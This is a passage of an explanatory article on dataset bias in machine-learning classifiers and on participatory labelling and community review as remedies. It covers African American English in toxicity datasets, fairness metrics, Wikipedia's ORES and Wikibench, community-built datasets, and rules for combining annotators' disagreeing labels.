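# Participatory labelling and community review as remedies for dataset bias

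## Where bias enters a dataset and where affected people can intervene

Participatory labelling and community review are methods for reducing bias in machine-learning systems by involving the people those systems affect. In participatory labelling, members of an affected group, such as targets of hate speech or applicants for benefits, judge the examples a system learns from and may also help write the categories and guidelines. In community review, affected people examine a finished system's output, report errors and harms, and sometimes propose corrections. Both methods address dataset bias, a systematic gap between a dataset and the people or judgements its makers want it to capture.

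### How a classifier learns from labels

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. For example, a toxicity filter sorts social media posts into toxic and acceptable ones. To build one, developers collect many posts, pay people to label each one, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the filter until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. This method is called supervised learning, and it takes the place of writing the filter's rules by hand. The people who label the posts are called annotators, and the label that developers treat as correct for a post is its gold label.

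*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes how developers usually divide the data. They train the model on the training data, compare versions of it on the validation data, and hold back the test data until the end to estimate how well the final model will do on new posts. The finished filter scores each post and flags those that score above a threshold the developers choose.

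The training procedure uses only the labels and has no separate measure of toxicity. If annotators regularly mark a harmless way of speaking as toxic, a model that reproduces their mistake will score better than one that avoids it.

The best-documented case concerns African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans though not unique to them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues studied about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks, had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Tweets that looked like AAE were labelled offensive much more often than others (a correlation of 0.42). They then trained a classifier on the tweets. It wrongly flagged as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that crowdworkers had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in English associated with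 white users.

Yet the same classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets, at 94.3% against 87.5%. This is probably because about 77% of the whole collection was labelled offensive, and AAE tweets even more often, so a classifier that calls nearly every AAE tweet offensive would seldom disagree with the labels. A developer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the filter worked better for AAE speakers than for anyone else.

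Those models are now outdated, but the problem persists. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five openly available systems on harmless English sentences that resemble hate speech, such as ones that quote an insult to object to it. The systems flagged between 26% and 61% of them. One small model flagged 52% of reclaimed slurs, which are insults that a group has turned into terms of solidarity. Human annotators separated the English hateful and harmless cases almost perfectly, although the test's creators had kept only cases on which most annotators agreed. The exact rates call for caution because all three authors work for or advise a company that develops moderation software, and three of the five systems were built to screen requests to chatbots rather than to moderate posts.

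### Missing people, bad labels and misleading tests

Suresh and Guttag imagine two colleagues who each try to fix a model by collecting more data on women. One has built a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles. It improves when she adds more pictures of women, because it had lacked examples. The other has built a program that predicts which job candidates are suitable, using ratings that people gave to past candidates. It rates few women as suitable, and adding more data does not help, because the original ratings were unfair to women and new ratings from the same source are unfair in the same way.

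A shortage of examples, which Suresh and Guttag call representation bias, can arise in a toxicity filter's dataset before any annotator sees a post. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, cite evidence that widely used language-identification programs are more likely to mistake African American English (AAE) for a language other than English. A developer who used such a program to keep only English posts would discard some AAE. Even in a representative sample, a group that makes up 5% of the population supplies only 5% of the examples, so the model has far less to learn from for that group than for the rest.

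Faults in labels are a form of measurement bias, because a label usually stands in for something harder to measure. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that used past health-care costs as its label for how much care a patient needed. The health system had historically spent too little on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

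Toxicity datasets use an annotator's reaction as the stand-in for toxicity, and that reaction depends on what the annotator knows. Sap and colleagues tested this by showing the same 1,351 tweets to a different set of annotators for each version of the task, with five annotators per tweet. Of the annotators who saw a tweet in African American English with no further information, 42.5% said it could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked annotators to consider the author's likely race. The researchers acknowledge that some of the drop may come from annotators not wanting to seem prejudiced. Three-quarters of the annotators were white.

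Evaluation bias enters through the test. Suresh and Guttag's example is commercial face-analysis software that did far worse on darker-skinned women than on other people. Darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common test collections, so errors on them barely changed the overall score. Wrong labels can also make a test misleading. Kuo, Halfaker and colleagues point out in *Wikibench* (2024) that if outsiders label innocuous African American English phrases as toxic, a test that uses those labels will undercount a toxicity filter's mistakes. When the filter wrongly flags a harmless post that was also labelled toxic, the test counts the result as correct.

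Better labels do little about some sources of harm. Suresh and Guttag include two in their framework: historical bias, where the data accurately describe an unjust world, and deployment bias, where people use a system for a purpose its makers did not intend. A later version, which *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) summarises, adds a third, choices made in training that widen the performance gap between groups.

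### How a vote can silence a small group

Several annotators usually judge each post, and developers need an aggregation rule to turn their answers into one gold label. The most common is majority voting, though others keep some or all of the disagreement.

Suppose that 5% of annotators belong to the group whose speech is at issue, and that five annotators, drawn at random, rate each post. Each has a 95% chance of coming from outside the group, so the chance that all five do is

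$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

About 77% of posts therefore get no rating from the group. Another 20% get one, which the other four annotators can outvote. The group holds three or more of the five votes on roughly one post in 860.

Hiring more annotators per post has limited benefit. If a group makes up 5% of the annotator pool, a post needs 59 randomly drawn annotators to have a 95% chance of at least one rating from that group. Even then, the group may contribute only one of the 59 ratings. Random drawing is also an optimistic assumption. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) notes that crowdsourcing projects often set no limit on how many items one person may label, so a few prolific annotators can dominate a dataset. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) examines a hate-speech collection in which 18 people produced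 all 86,529 labels, and a 5% share of 18 annotators is less than one person.

Prabhakaran and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well individual annotators agreed with the majority label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. For disgust, 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3, as did about a third of the 1,481 annotators who judged whether a text was positive or negative. Only the positive/negative dataset recorded annotators' demographics. White annotators in that dataset averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant gap but a small one compared with the variation within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26). Gender and politics made no significant difference. These results are strong evidence that majority voting hides individual views, but only modest evidence, from one dataset, that it hides one race's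 views more than another's.

The effect may be larger where the text is about the group. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) argues that majority voting often hides the opinion of the people a statement targets. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that most demographic groups judged some items unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. The researchers extracted rules that describe each group's judgements and propose adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's. Those rules can only make a model flag more, so they might catch abuse that the majority overlooked, but they would not help AAE speakers who complain that the filter already flags too much.

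### Krippendorff's alpha

Studies of labelling often report how far annotators agree, and many use Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement among the annotators and $D_e$ is the disagreement one would expect if chance had assigned the labels. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement. An alpha of 0 means that the annotators agree no more than chance would make them. Unlike simpler scores, alpha works for any number of annotators and for data with gaps, which suits projects where each person sees only some of the items.

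The correction for chance matters a good deal. In Krippendorff's smallest example, two people make a yes-or-no judgement about ten items and agree on six. But 14 of their 20 answers are "no", and two people answering at random in those proportions would agree on more than half the items on average, so alpha is only 0.095.

A low alpha can mean either that annotators were careless or that they saw the matter differently. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, criticises the widespread habit of assuming carelessness and treating disagreement as noise. A high alpha can also be misleading, because five outsiders who misread a dialect in the same way will agree perfectly.

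### Three measures of fairness

Alpha describes annotators. To describe what a model does to different groups, researchers compare rates of favourable decisions and rates of error. For a toxicity filter, the favourable decision is to leave a post up. The true positive rate (TPR) is then the share of acceptable posts that stay up, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of toxic posts that stay up. (Writers on moderation often use "false positive" the other way round, for a harmless post that a filter flags.)

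The demographic parity ratio ignores errors and compares only how often each group gets the favourable decision:

$$\text{demographic parity ratio} = \frac{\text{lowest group's rate of favourable decisions}}{\text{highest group's rate of favourable decisions}}$$

A ratio of 1 means equal rates. The equal opportunity difference compares the treatment of people who deserve the favourable decision. With B as the disadvantaged group and A as the advantaged one, the software library TransparentAI gives it as

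$$\text{equal opportunity difference} = TPR_B - TPR_A$$

The average odds difference brings in both kinds of error. In AIF360, another such library, the formula is

$$\text{average odds difference} = \frac{(FPR_B - FPR_A) + (TPR_B - TPR_A)}{2}$$

For both differences, 0 is the ideal. The numbers below are invented. Group B speaks a dialect that the filter misreads.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
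| Acceptable posts | 60 | 70 |
| Acceptable posts left up | 54 (90%) | 49 (70%) |
| Toxic posts | 40 | 30 |
| Toxic posts left up | 4 (10%) | 9 (30%) |
| All posts left up | 58 of 100 | 58 of 100 |

The filter is perfectly fair by two measures: its demographic parity ratio is 58/58, or 1, and its average odds difference is (0.20 − 0.20)/2, or 0. But its equal opportunity difference is 0.70 − 0.90, or −0.20, because it removes 30% of group B's acceptable posts and only 10% of group A's. The average odds difference doesn't reflect this gap because group B's toxic posts also stay up more often, and the two gaps cancel. AIF360 also offers the average odds error, which averages the absolute values of the two gaps and is 0.20 here.

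These measures can also conflict. Suppose a developer repairs the filter so that group B gets the same 90% and 10% rates as group A. Group B now has 66 posts left up against group A's 58, because more of its posts were acceptable, and the demographic parity ratio drops from 1 to 0.88. No setting can equalise both those error rates and the totals. Some practitioners treat any ratio above 0.8 as fair, but Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a guide for users of another software library, traces that cut-off to US employment law and rejects its use elsewhere.

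Another weakness of measures built on error rates is that researchers calculate them as if the recorded labels were correct. If outside annotators had marked as toxic the 21 acceptable posts that the filter took down from group B, the dataset would show 49 acceptable posts from group B, all left up. The equal opportunity difference would then be +0.10, in group B's favour, even though the filter's decisions were the same. This matters for any study of community labelling because any reported gain in fairness depends on whose labels the researchers scored the model against.

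### Label, audit, correct

The idea that people should have a say in the technology they live with is older than machine learning. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, trace it to Scandinavian researchers of the 1970s and 1980s, who wanted workers to have more control over their jobs. Large American companies took up participatory design in the same years because involving users produced better office products at lower cost. AI researchers adopted it late, and critics have long warned that participation changes little when participants have no power.

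In 2016, feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowdworkers about what counted as hate speech, according to Prabhakaran and colleagues. This was an early sign in hate-speech research that the choice of annotators mattered, and it came before the 2019 findings on African American English (AAE).

Affected people can step in at three points: they can label data, audit a model's outputs, or correct the model.

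Participatory labelling can address faulty labels in both training and test data, but it can't supply posts from people whom the data collectors never reached. A community could relabel 10,000 posts, but if none of them is in African American English, the model learns nothing about that dialect. The benefit can also be lost when labels are combined by vote, if the group is outvoted.

Belonging to a group doesn't guarantee different labels either. Munir and colleagues cite evidence that annotators more readily flag hate speech aimed at their own race, but in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators' race made no difference to how toxic they rated AAE posts. Those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate these posts as more toxic. Recruiting Black annotators without considering their attitudes or familiarity with the dialect might therefore change the labels in the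 running example very little. Task design also affects labels. Munir and colleagues describe a shift towards having people check machine-proposed labels, and people who do this tend to confirm any plausible suggestion.

An audit can reveal people missing from the data as well as bad labels, because it starts from what the system does. Kuo and colleagues mention Twitter users who discovered that the site's automatic image cropping favoured lighter-skinned faces. But an audit doesn't change anything unless someone acts on it. The algorithm that used cost as a measure of need improved only when someone reformulated it, and the face-analysis findings had an effect because developers then tested their systems on more balanced collections of faces. Kuo and colleagues add that audits typically ask people to find failures and seldom ask what they would want the system to do. In their own project,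 Wikipedia editors built a test set for the site's moderation tools, so that the tools could be tested against the community's judgement.

Correction changes the model in response to an objection, through new labels, different weights on the factors the model considers, or a different threshold. In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (2023), for example, members of the public marked a model's decisions on loan applications as fair or unfair, and the researchers used a type of model that could take in such feedback. Correction does more than an audit, but its effect is limited by the change chosen. Raising a toxicity filter's threshold will stop it from flagging some harmless AAE posts, but will also let through more of the abuse aimed at AAE speakers. Sabadin and colleagues therefore advise developers not to consider a fix for over-flagging finished until they have measured how it affects the same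 community's protection from abuse.

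## How affected communities label data

Many of the decisions that shape a dataset come before or after labelling. In an ordinary project, the developers choose the purpose, the items and the categories. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reimagining Data Work* that annotators in such projects have very little influence over what the labels mean.

Participatory labelling gives affected people some of those decisions, though rarely all of them. The work tends to divide roughly as follows.

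| Step | What participants may decide | What developers usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Define the community | Whether they belong to it, and who is missing | Whom to invite first |
| Agree the purpose | Which uses they would accept or oppose | The subject, and the plan to build a dataset at all |
| Write categories and guidelines | What to add, redefine or merge | The first draft |
| Recruit | How much work to take on, and whether to lead a group | The number of places, the budget and the pay |
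| Label | The label for each item, and sometimes extra items | The software and most of the items |
| Discuss disagreements | Which cases to raise and what to argue | When discussion happens and what to record |
| Relabel | Whether to change their minds | Whether the software lets them |
| Document and release | What to warn later users about | Hosting, access and the launch of any model |

The developers' first draft of the categories matters even when participants are free to rewrite it, because people tend to discuss the categories they are shown. How much participants decide also depends on how they work together. Some projects hold workshops, some rely on an existing online community, and others ask participants to supply the items as well as the labels.

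### Workshops on news of gender-related violence

Gao and colleagues set out to build a dataset of news articles about gender-related violence and feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. They had in mind a tool that could, for example, warn a journalist that a draft blames the victim, but they left open whether anyone should build it. They recruited participants through a network of activists, journalists and researchers who already worked on the subject, and through journalists' organisations. The participants therefore had a field of work in common, rather than a country or a personal experience of violence.

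In all, 79 people from 35 countries took part between December 2024 and October 2025. Fifty attended the first workshop, which was held online in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The researchers had drafted a taxonomy of good and bad reporting practices, based on existing guidelines for journalists. Participants worked in groups of five to ten, where they read one to three articles, labelled them and discussed their choices.

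The discussions soon changed the task. The researchers added images because participants argued that a photograph can frame a story as much as the text does. Participants also proposed a category for sentences that use the passive voice to excuse the perpetrator, which is common in Spanish-language news. In one group, the facilitator demonstrated the software with an already labelled article, and participants found six more problems in it.

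The attempt to write one taxonomy for everyone failed. The English draft gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language. In Spanish this became *crimen pasional*, a phrase long used to excuse such killings. Participants also disagreed about whether an article should give the exact location of a crime, because customs differ between jurisdictions. Journalists differ on whether to name the victim. Some do it to honour her memory, while Korean media usually withhold names to protect the family's privacy. Among Apache peoples and some Aboriginal groups in Australia, naming the dead breaks a taboo.

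The researchers decided against putting these questions to a vote because Spanish speakers made up 60% of the first workshop and Portuguese speakers only 8%. Instead, they split the project by language, with a Spanish workshop of 31 people in May 2025 and an English one of 14 in July. They now aimed for what they call a "tactical consensus", an agreement that participants negotiate for one setting because software needs fixed categories. People can accept such an agreement while still disagreeing about the wider question.

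The participatory labelling worked better in Spanish than in English. Most of the Spanish speakers came from Latin America, and the organisers could group them by country or region. One group discussed how a report of "machete blows" carries a stigma in the Caribbean that a report of a shooting may not carry elsewhere. The group widened the category for "othering", or portraying people as alien, to include details of a crime that hint at social class. The English speakers lived as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and for most of them English was a second language. They discussed the differences between "honour killing", "dowry death" and feminicide at length, but found it hard to turn the discussion into shared rules. An Egyptian participant added that English-language reporting in her region was usually more progressive than Arabic reporting. If so, English articles alone would miss much of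 the problem, however well people labelled them.

After the workshops, 28 people continued labelling at home. They each labelled between 1 and 60 articles, with an average of 15.5, for a total of about 430 sets of labels. They also noticed that the collection had few examples of responsible reporting and looked for more.

The project is good evidence that participants will change categories in ways researchers did not foresee. It does not show that the changes improve a model, because the researchers did not have a second group label the same articles in the usual way. Some participants came to doubt that a model was needed, and one hoped the discussions might make an AI system unnecessary. The project also did not treat every language equally. Each extra workshop added to the organisers' work, and the Portuguese speakers, the smallest group, were still waiting for their workshop when the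 organisers published their account.

### Workshops on anti-autistic language

Rizvi's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, describes a smaller project in which the same six people did repeated rounds of labelling. They labelled English sentences from Twitter and Reddit for prejudice against autistic people, drawn from a pool of 11,596 sentences that mentioned autism or contained a related slur. An autistic researcher led the study, and four of the six annotators were neurodivergent, a term that covers autism as well as conditions such as ADHD and dyslexia.

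The researchers chose the sentences and wrote the first guidelines. After each round, the annotators discussed the sentences they had disagreed on, and the researchers revised the labels. The first version had three labels: explicitly ableist (openly prejudiced against disabled people), implicitly ableist, and not ableist. Annotators asked for a fourth label for sentences unrelated to autism. The next version also separated prejudice against autistic people from prejudice against disabled people in general.

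These finer distinctions were hard to use. Annotators could not agree on where to put a slur that people use against several groups, and agreement barely improved. In a final design session they reduced the scheme to two labels, anti-autistic or not. The researchers had assumed that the difference between explicit and implicit prejudice would matter to the annotators, but the annotators were happy to drop it.

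Agreement was about −0.3 in the first round, which is worse than chance. It rose to 0.2 in the second round and to a moderate level later. Rizvi converted all the scores to a two-way choice before comparing them, so the improvement is not simply due to having fewer labels to choose from. But the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the new labels, because each round used different sentences, the annotators were gaining practice, and no comparison group worked without discussion.

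Discussion changed individual judgements too. The annotators first labelled a sentence about autistic children's "atypical" responses to other people's distress as implicitly ableist. They changed the label to explicitly ableist after discussing the assumption that there is one normal kind of brain, from which autistic people deviate. They asked for a way to correct earlier labels, and the researchers gave them a glossary that they could update as they worked.

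Half the annotators had labelled certain sentences "ableist but not anti-autistic" when working alone, but none did when working together. They also felt less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist" in front of others, and tended to choose "unrelated" instead. It is hard to tell whether these changes came from learning or from group pressure, and a project that stores only the labels people settled on after discussion loses the evidence needed to investigate.

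The simpler, two-label scheme also hid some uncertainty. One post said that somebody had run a bad "Autism Speaks race". Autism Speaks is an American organisation that many autistic activists criticise, and without more context the annotators couldn't tell whether the remark was hostile. Such a sentence counts as "not anti-autistic", along with sentences that everyone found harmless. Rizvi also warns that an annotator who can't tell who is speaking may make the opposite mistake and mark an autistic person's reclaimed slur as abuse.

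Rizvi's larger dataset, *AUTALIC* (2024), addresses part of this problem by showing annotators the sentences around the one they are judging. It contains 2,400 English sentences from Reddit, which nine trained annotators labelled in groups of three. They could choose "needs more context", but on their advice the researchers merged that label with "not ableist" when calculating agreement. In the final version, 242 sentences, about 10%, are labelled anti-autistic.

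### Wikipedia's labelling campaigns

Workshop participants go home when the workshop ends, but Wikipedia's volunteer editors already had shared rules, places to argue and a reason to keep going. Many of them check new edits for vandalism and other damage. From the mid-2010s they could use ORES, a service that scored edits automatically. Halfaker and Geiger (2020), in *ORES*, report that it had grown to 110 classifiers for 44 languages. Halfaker led its development at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers, so this is largely the builders' own account.

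Volunteers who wanted a classifier for their language edition asked the ORES team for one. The team judged whether it was feasible and worked out with the volunteers what it should predict. The team used old records as labels where it could, such as the grades that editors of the Portuguese edition had been giving articles for years. Otherwise the volunteers ran a labelling campaign with software called Wiki Labels. Staff drew a sample and helped design the questions, and the volunteers recruited people to answer them.

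A labelling campaign could take a lot of work because some models needed tens of thousands of labels. The statistics for one English model covered 19,445 edits, of which only 743 were damaging. Volunteers had to review thousands of harmless edits to find a few hundred damaging ones.

The patrollers changed what the models predicted by telling the team that a vandal and a confused newcomer can do the same damage to an article but need very different replies. The team therefore had labellers judge separately whether an edit was damaging and whether the editor had acted in good faith, and built a model for each judgement. The labelling form also hid the editor's identity, to reduce prejudice against certain kinds of editor.

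Volunteers on the Basque Wikipedia, a much smaller community, had no graded articles, so one of them drafted a quality scale and the team built a labelling campaign around it. After using the model for a year, the volunteers noticed that it gave too much weight to category links, which connect an article to others on the same subject. They asked the team to remove this factor. The model's test scores fell slightly, but editors reported that its ratings matched their idea of quality better.

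The team, rather than the volunteers, had the final say on whether a model went live, and Halfaker and Geiger admit that the team became a stronger gatekeeper than they had planned.

According to Kuo and colleagues, Wiki Labels gave each edit to a single volunteer, who worked alone and did not see anyone else's answers. Each label therefore recorded one person's judgement, though it appeared to be the community's. Volunteers also complained that they had to leave their normal work to label edits, even though they already judged edits all day as patrollers.

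### Wikibench

Kuo and colleagues interviewed eight Wikipedians about these problems and then built a replacement, Wikibench. Wikibench adds a small form to the page where patrollers already inspect edits. The patroller records whether the edit is damaging, whether it was made in good faith and how confident they are, and can add a note. The first person's answer becomes a provisional "primary label". Anyone can change it without a vote, as with a Wikipedia article, and the software encourages people to discuss disagreements. Each person's label stays on record next to the primary one, so later users can see which edits divided people.

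In a one-week trial, 12 volunteers labelled 757 edits on the English Wikipedia. The researchers supplied the two questions and set a minimum amount of work. The volunteers then took over several decisions that nobody had asked them to make:

- They rewrote the definition of damage. The argument began with an edit that added more links to an article already full of them. Some thought this made the article harder to read, and others thought it did no real harm. The new definition compares the article before and after the edit, and treats an edit that makes no difference as not damaging.
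- They removed edits that administrators had since hidden from public view, because they wanted anyone to be able to inspect the whole dataset.
- They wrote a warning that the data did not represent Wikipedia's edits in general. Sixty-one per cent of the primary labels were "damaging", far more than in ordinary editing.

Notes from other participants also helped people judge individual edits. One volunteer saw nothing wrong with an added picture of a Southeast Asian coffee product until a participant from Singapore explained that the company logo made it a copyright violation.

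Kuo and colleagues ran a small test of whether the new labels were better. They had the volunteers use Wikibench to relabel 90 edits that already had labels from Wiki Labels. The two sets of labels differed on 33 edits. Five other Wikipedians then discussed these edits without seeing either set of labels, and their decisions tended to match Wikibench's. This is encouraging, but the five reached their decisions by the same kind of discussion that Wikibench imitates, so they were more likely to agree with its labels than with those of people who had worked alone.

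Getting several people to label each edit in Wikibench proved difficult. At least two people labelled 79% of the edits added while all the volunteers were active, but only 57% of those added as people began to leave. Without steady participation, more edits end up with the one-person labels that Wikibench was meant to replace. One volunteer also worried that less experienced editors would copy well-known ones, because everybody could see who had chosen which label.

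Ten of the 12 volunteers patrolled Wikipedia daily. The study did not set out to recruit newcomers, who are badly affected by a patrolling tool's mistakes when patrollers wrongly remove their edits. Halfaker and Geiger cite research that attributes a long decline in the number of editors to impersonal quality control, so newcomers might well have defined "damaging" differently.

### What replaced ORES

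The Wikimedia Foundation has since moved away from models that depend on these campaigns. It asked people who used ORES to switch to Lift Wing, a newer system that also runs the old ORES models. In *Help migrate WikiLoop*, a request to the maintainers of one patrolling tool, Wikimedia staff offered new models called Revert Risk to replace the damage and good-faith models. Someone later noted on Wikimedia's task tracker that it is misleading to say ORES "today" hosts about 110 models, so the 2020 figure appears to be out of date.

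The Revert Risk model learns from records of which edits other editors undid, so it needs no labelling campaign. This helps small communities because a model that doesn't depend on language can serve all of the roughly 330 wikis, whereas separate models had been built for only about 33. But editors undo edits for many reasons, and volunteers no longer get to say what counts as damage.

Kuo and colleagues compared ORES and Revert Risk on the Wikibench data. Given one damaging and one harmless edit, ORES rated the damaging one as riskier 84% of the time and Revert Risk 79%. Revert Risk was also more likely to flag harmless edits. In one case, it flagged an edit made to counter vandalism, which the vandal had repeatedly undone.

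The result modestly favours models trained on volunteers' labels. Wikibench collected labels for almost the same question that ORES was trained on, which gave ORES an advantage, and the 757 edits were not a representative sample. Halfaker, who had led the work on ORES, was also one of the researchers. The Foundation's own tests, which used records of undone edits, had favoured Revert Risk, so each model did better on the kind of label it was trained on.

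### Communities that supply the data

Because relabelling can't fill gaps in a collection, some communities have gathered the items themselves.

Masakhane, a network of researchers and volunteers who work on African languages, is one of the best-known examples. Several hundred people joined its early work on machine translation, including speakers with no formal training in the field who could find texts, translate them or judge a model's output. In 2020 the network published translation benchmarks, or standard tests, for more than 30 languages. Fluent speakers had checked the translations for only about a third of these languages. For the rest, readers had to rely on automatic scores, which can miss errors that a speaker would notice immediately.

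World Wide Dishes asked people to describe dishes from their own regions on a public website, which its organisers publicised through social networks. The organisers used the resulting 765 dishes, with names in 131 languages, to test how well language models and image generators represented food from different places. Contributors could add dishes that were missing from web-scraped collections. But 765 dishes spread over so many languages leaves only a handful for most of them, and an appeal through social networks reaches the organisers' contacts first.

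The StammerTalk project collected recordings of Chinese speakers who stutter. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) describes how speech researchers who stutter invited anyone who identified as a stutterer to take part. The recordings included conversations about living with a stutter and voice assistant commands. Participants wanted the dataset to be public, although the usual advice for sensitive speech is to restrict access. In a survey afterwards, both speakers and researchers described the work as empowering, but a core team had designed the project before the other speakers joined.

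### Why a community may refuse

Sheppard and colleagues, who worked at Meta's AI research laboratory, propose a framework for collecting speech from queer people, a group with stronger reasons for caution. They define queer people as anyone who identifies as having a non-normative sexuality, gender identity or sexual characteristics. The framework is a set of questions to settle before and during a project, and they have not yet used it to collect data.

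Speech datasets often record each speaker's gender. This reveals little about most speakers, but it identifies a non-binary speaker as a member of a group that faces hostility, and the voice itself can reveal who the person is. Queer people also have grounds to distrust whoever might obtain the recordings, since researchers have tried to build systems that detect whether someone is gay, and others have used location data to target clinics that treat transgender people. In interviews, transgender and non-binary users of voice assistants said they had very little trust in AI developers.

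A lack of data about a group can also make it hard to measure how poorly models serve that group. Sheppard and colleagues cite a test of speech-recognition models that compared speakers listed as male, female and "other". None of the models worked best for the "other" group, but it had only 8 to 86 speakers, depending on the language, too few to establish how serious the problem was.

The framework starts by identifying the community the project would serve and whom it might leave out. Members then decide what kind of speech to collect, who may use it and how to store it. The next step covers the different ways of taking part, and the last covers individual choices, such as whether to withdraw a recording. Later decisions can lead members to reconsider earlier ones. For example, they might decide that conversations about queer life would be the best material for testing whether a system treats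 their speech as toxic. But such conversations are also the most revealing, and the project might have to delete many of them.

Sheppard and colleagues ask whether some people's data should be shared at all, which leads to the question of whether anyone should collect it, although they do not argue that communities should refuse to be recorded. A right to withdraw gives limited protection once other people have downloaded a recording or trained a model on it. Individual consent is also limited, because recordings from people who are happy to be identified could help someone build a system that identifies people who are not. Only a group decision not to start recording would protect the others from that use.

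## Combining labels when annotators disagree

A community can label every post in a dataset and still have no effect on the model, because developers usually reduce the labels on each post to one before training, and the rule they use may discard the community's labels.

Suppose a post contains a reclaimed slur. Three members of the group it refers to rate its toxicity 2, 2 and 4 on a five-point scale, and three outsiders rate it 4, 4 and 5. A rating above 3 counts as toxic. The ratings are invented, but the set-up is real: Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, collected three ingroup and three outgroup ratings for each of 6,822 posts, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of them. The verdict on the invented post depends on the rule:

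| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Toxic |
| Ingroup labels as gold | Not toxic |
| Weighting by group | Toxic, unless the group makes up more than three-quarters of the population the developer has in mind |
| Keeping the whole distribution | None until someone sets a threshold |
| Predicting each annotator | None until someone decides whose predictions count |
| Jury learning | Toxic, unless the ingroup fills at least 10 of 12 seats on a simulated jury |

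### Votes and weights

The first three rules are versions of one formula. Let $v_j$ be 1 if annotator $j$ called the post toxic and 0 if not, and let $w_j$ be the weight of that annotator's vote. The post counts as toxic if

$$\frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j w_j} > \frac{1}{2}$$

Majority vote gives every annotator a weight of 1. Four of the six annotators rated the post above 3, so majority vote labels it toxic. Averaging the ratings gives the same label, because the mean of 3.5 is also above 3.

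Using ingroup labels as gold means setting the outsiders' weights to 0. Only one of the three remaining votes is for "toxic", so the post stays up. Suvarna and colleagues use the ingroup's ratings this way to train and test their models. *When the Majority is Wrong* gives the main argument for listening to the targeted group, which is that its members bear the harm and are likely to know most about it.

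The ingroup rule is still a majority vote, but among fewer raters. It now discards the judgment of the ingroup member who found the post toxic, and with only three raters, one careless answer can reverse the label. The rule is also unclear for a post that accuses one group of harming another, because both groups have a stake in it.

Developers can also choose weights between these extremes. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) adjusts a pool of annotators to match a chosen population. Each annotator in group $s$ gets the weight

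$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s}$$

where $P_s$ is the group's share of the population and $S_s$ is its share of the annotators. The method then copies each annotator's labels in proportion to the weight, so that an ordinary training procedure can use them.

In the example, each side supplied half of the ratings. If the group makes up 5% of the general public, its members get a weight of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and the outsiders get 1.9. This is equivalent to counting each outsider's rating 19 times and each member's once, so "toxic" wins by 58 votes to 2. Weighting the ratings to match the public therefore gives the group less influence than it had under a simple majority vote.

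On a forum where the group makes up 80% of members, ingroup votes get a weight of 1.6 and outgroup votes 0.4, so "toxic" gets only 47% of the vote. The verdict changes once the group's share passes 75%, because an ingroup vote then counts for more than three times an outgroup vote. The formula doesn't determine which population's judgments the filter should reflect, so a developer who weights by group has to decide.

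### Keeping the whole distribution

Instead of choosing a winner, a developer can train the model on the shares of annotators who gave each answer. Researchers call this a soft label. For the example post, the soft label is one-third for a rating of 2, one-half for 4 and one-sixth for 5. If $p(y)$ is the share of annotators who chose rating $y$ and $q(y)$ is the share the model predicts, training often tries to minimise the cross-entropy

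$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)$$

which is lowest when the two distributions are the same.

A filter trained this way can distinguish a post that everyone finds toxic from one that two-thirds of people find toxic, but someone still has to set the threshold for removal. A filter that removes posts when it predicts that more than half of annotators would object would remove the example post, while one with a threshold of 70% would leave it up.

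Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) object in *Jury Learning* that developers need to know who disagrees, as well as how many. If all three ingroup members and one outsider called a second post toxic, it would have the same 67% share of "toxic" votes as the first. Removing it would follow the group's wishes, while removing the first post would go against them.

### Predicting each annotator

A per-annotator model keeps track of who gave which label. In the common design, one shared part of the model reads the post and a separate output layer for each annotator predicts that person's answer. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, write the training objective as

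$$\min_\theta \sum_i \sum_{j \in A_i} \ell\big(y_{ij},\, p_\theta^{(j)}(y \mid x_i)\big)$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s label for post $x_i$, $A_i$ is the set of people who labelled that post, $\theta$ is the set of numbers that training adjusts, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The example post now provides six training examples instead of one. Separate layers become impractical with thousands of annotators, so newer models often represent each person by a list of numbers, which they take as input along with the text.

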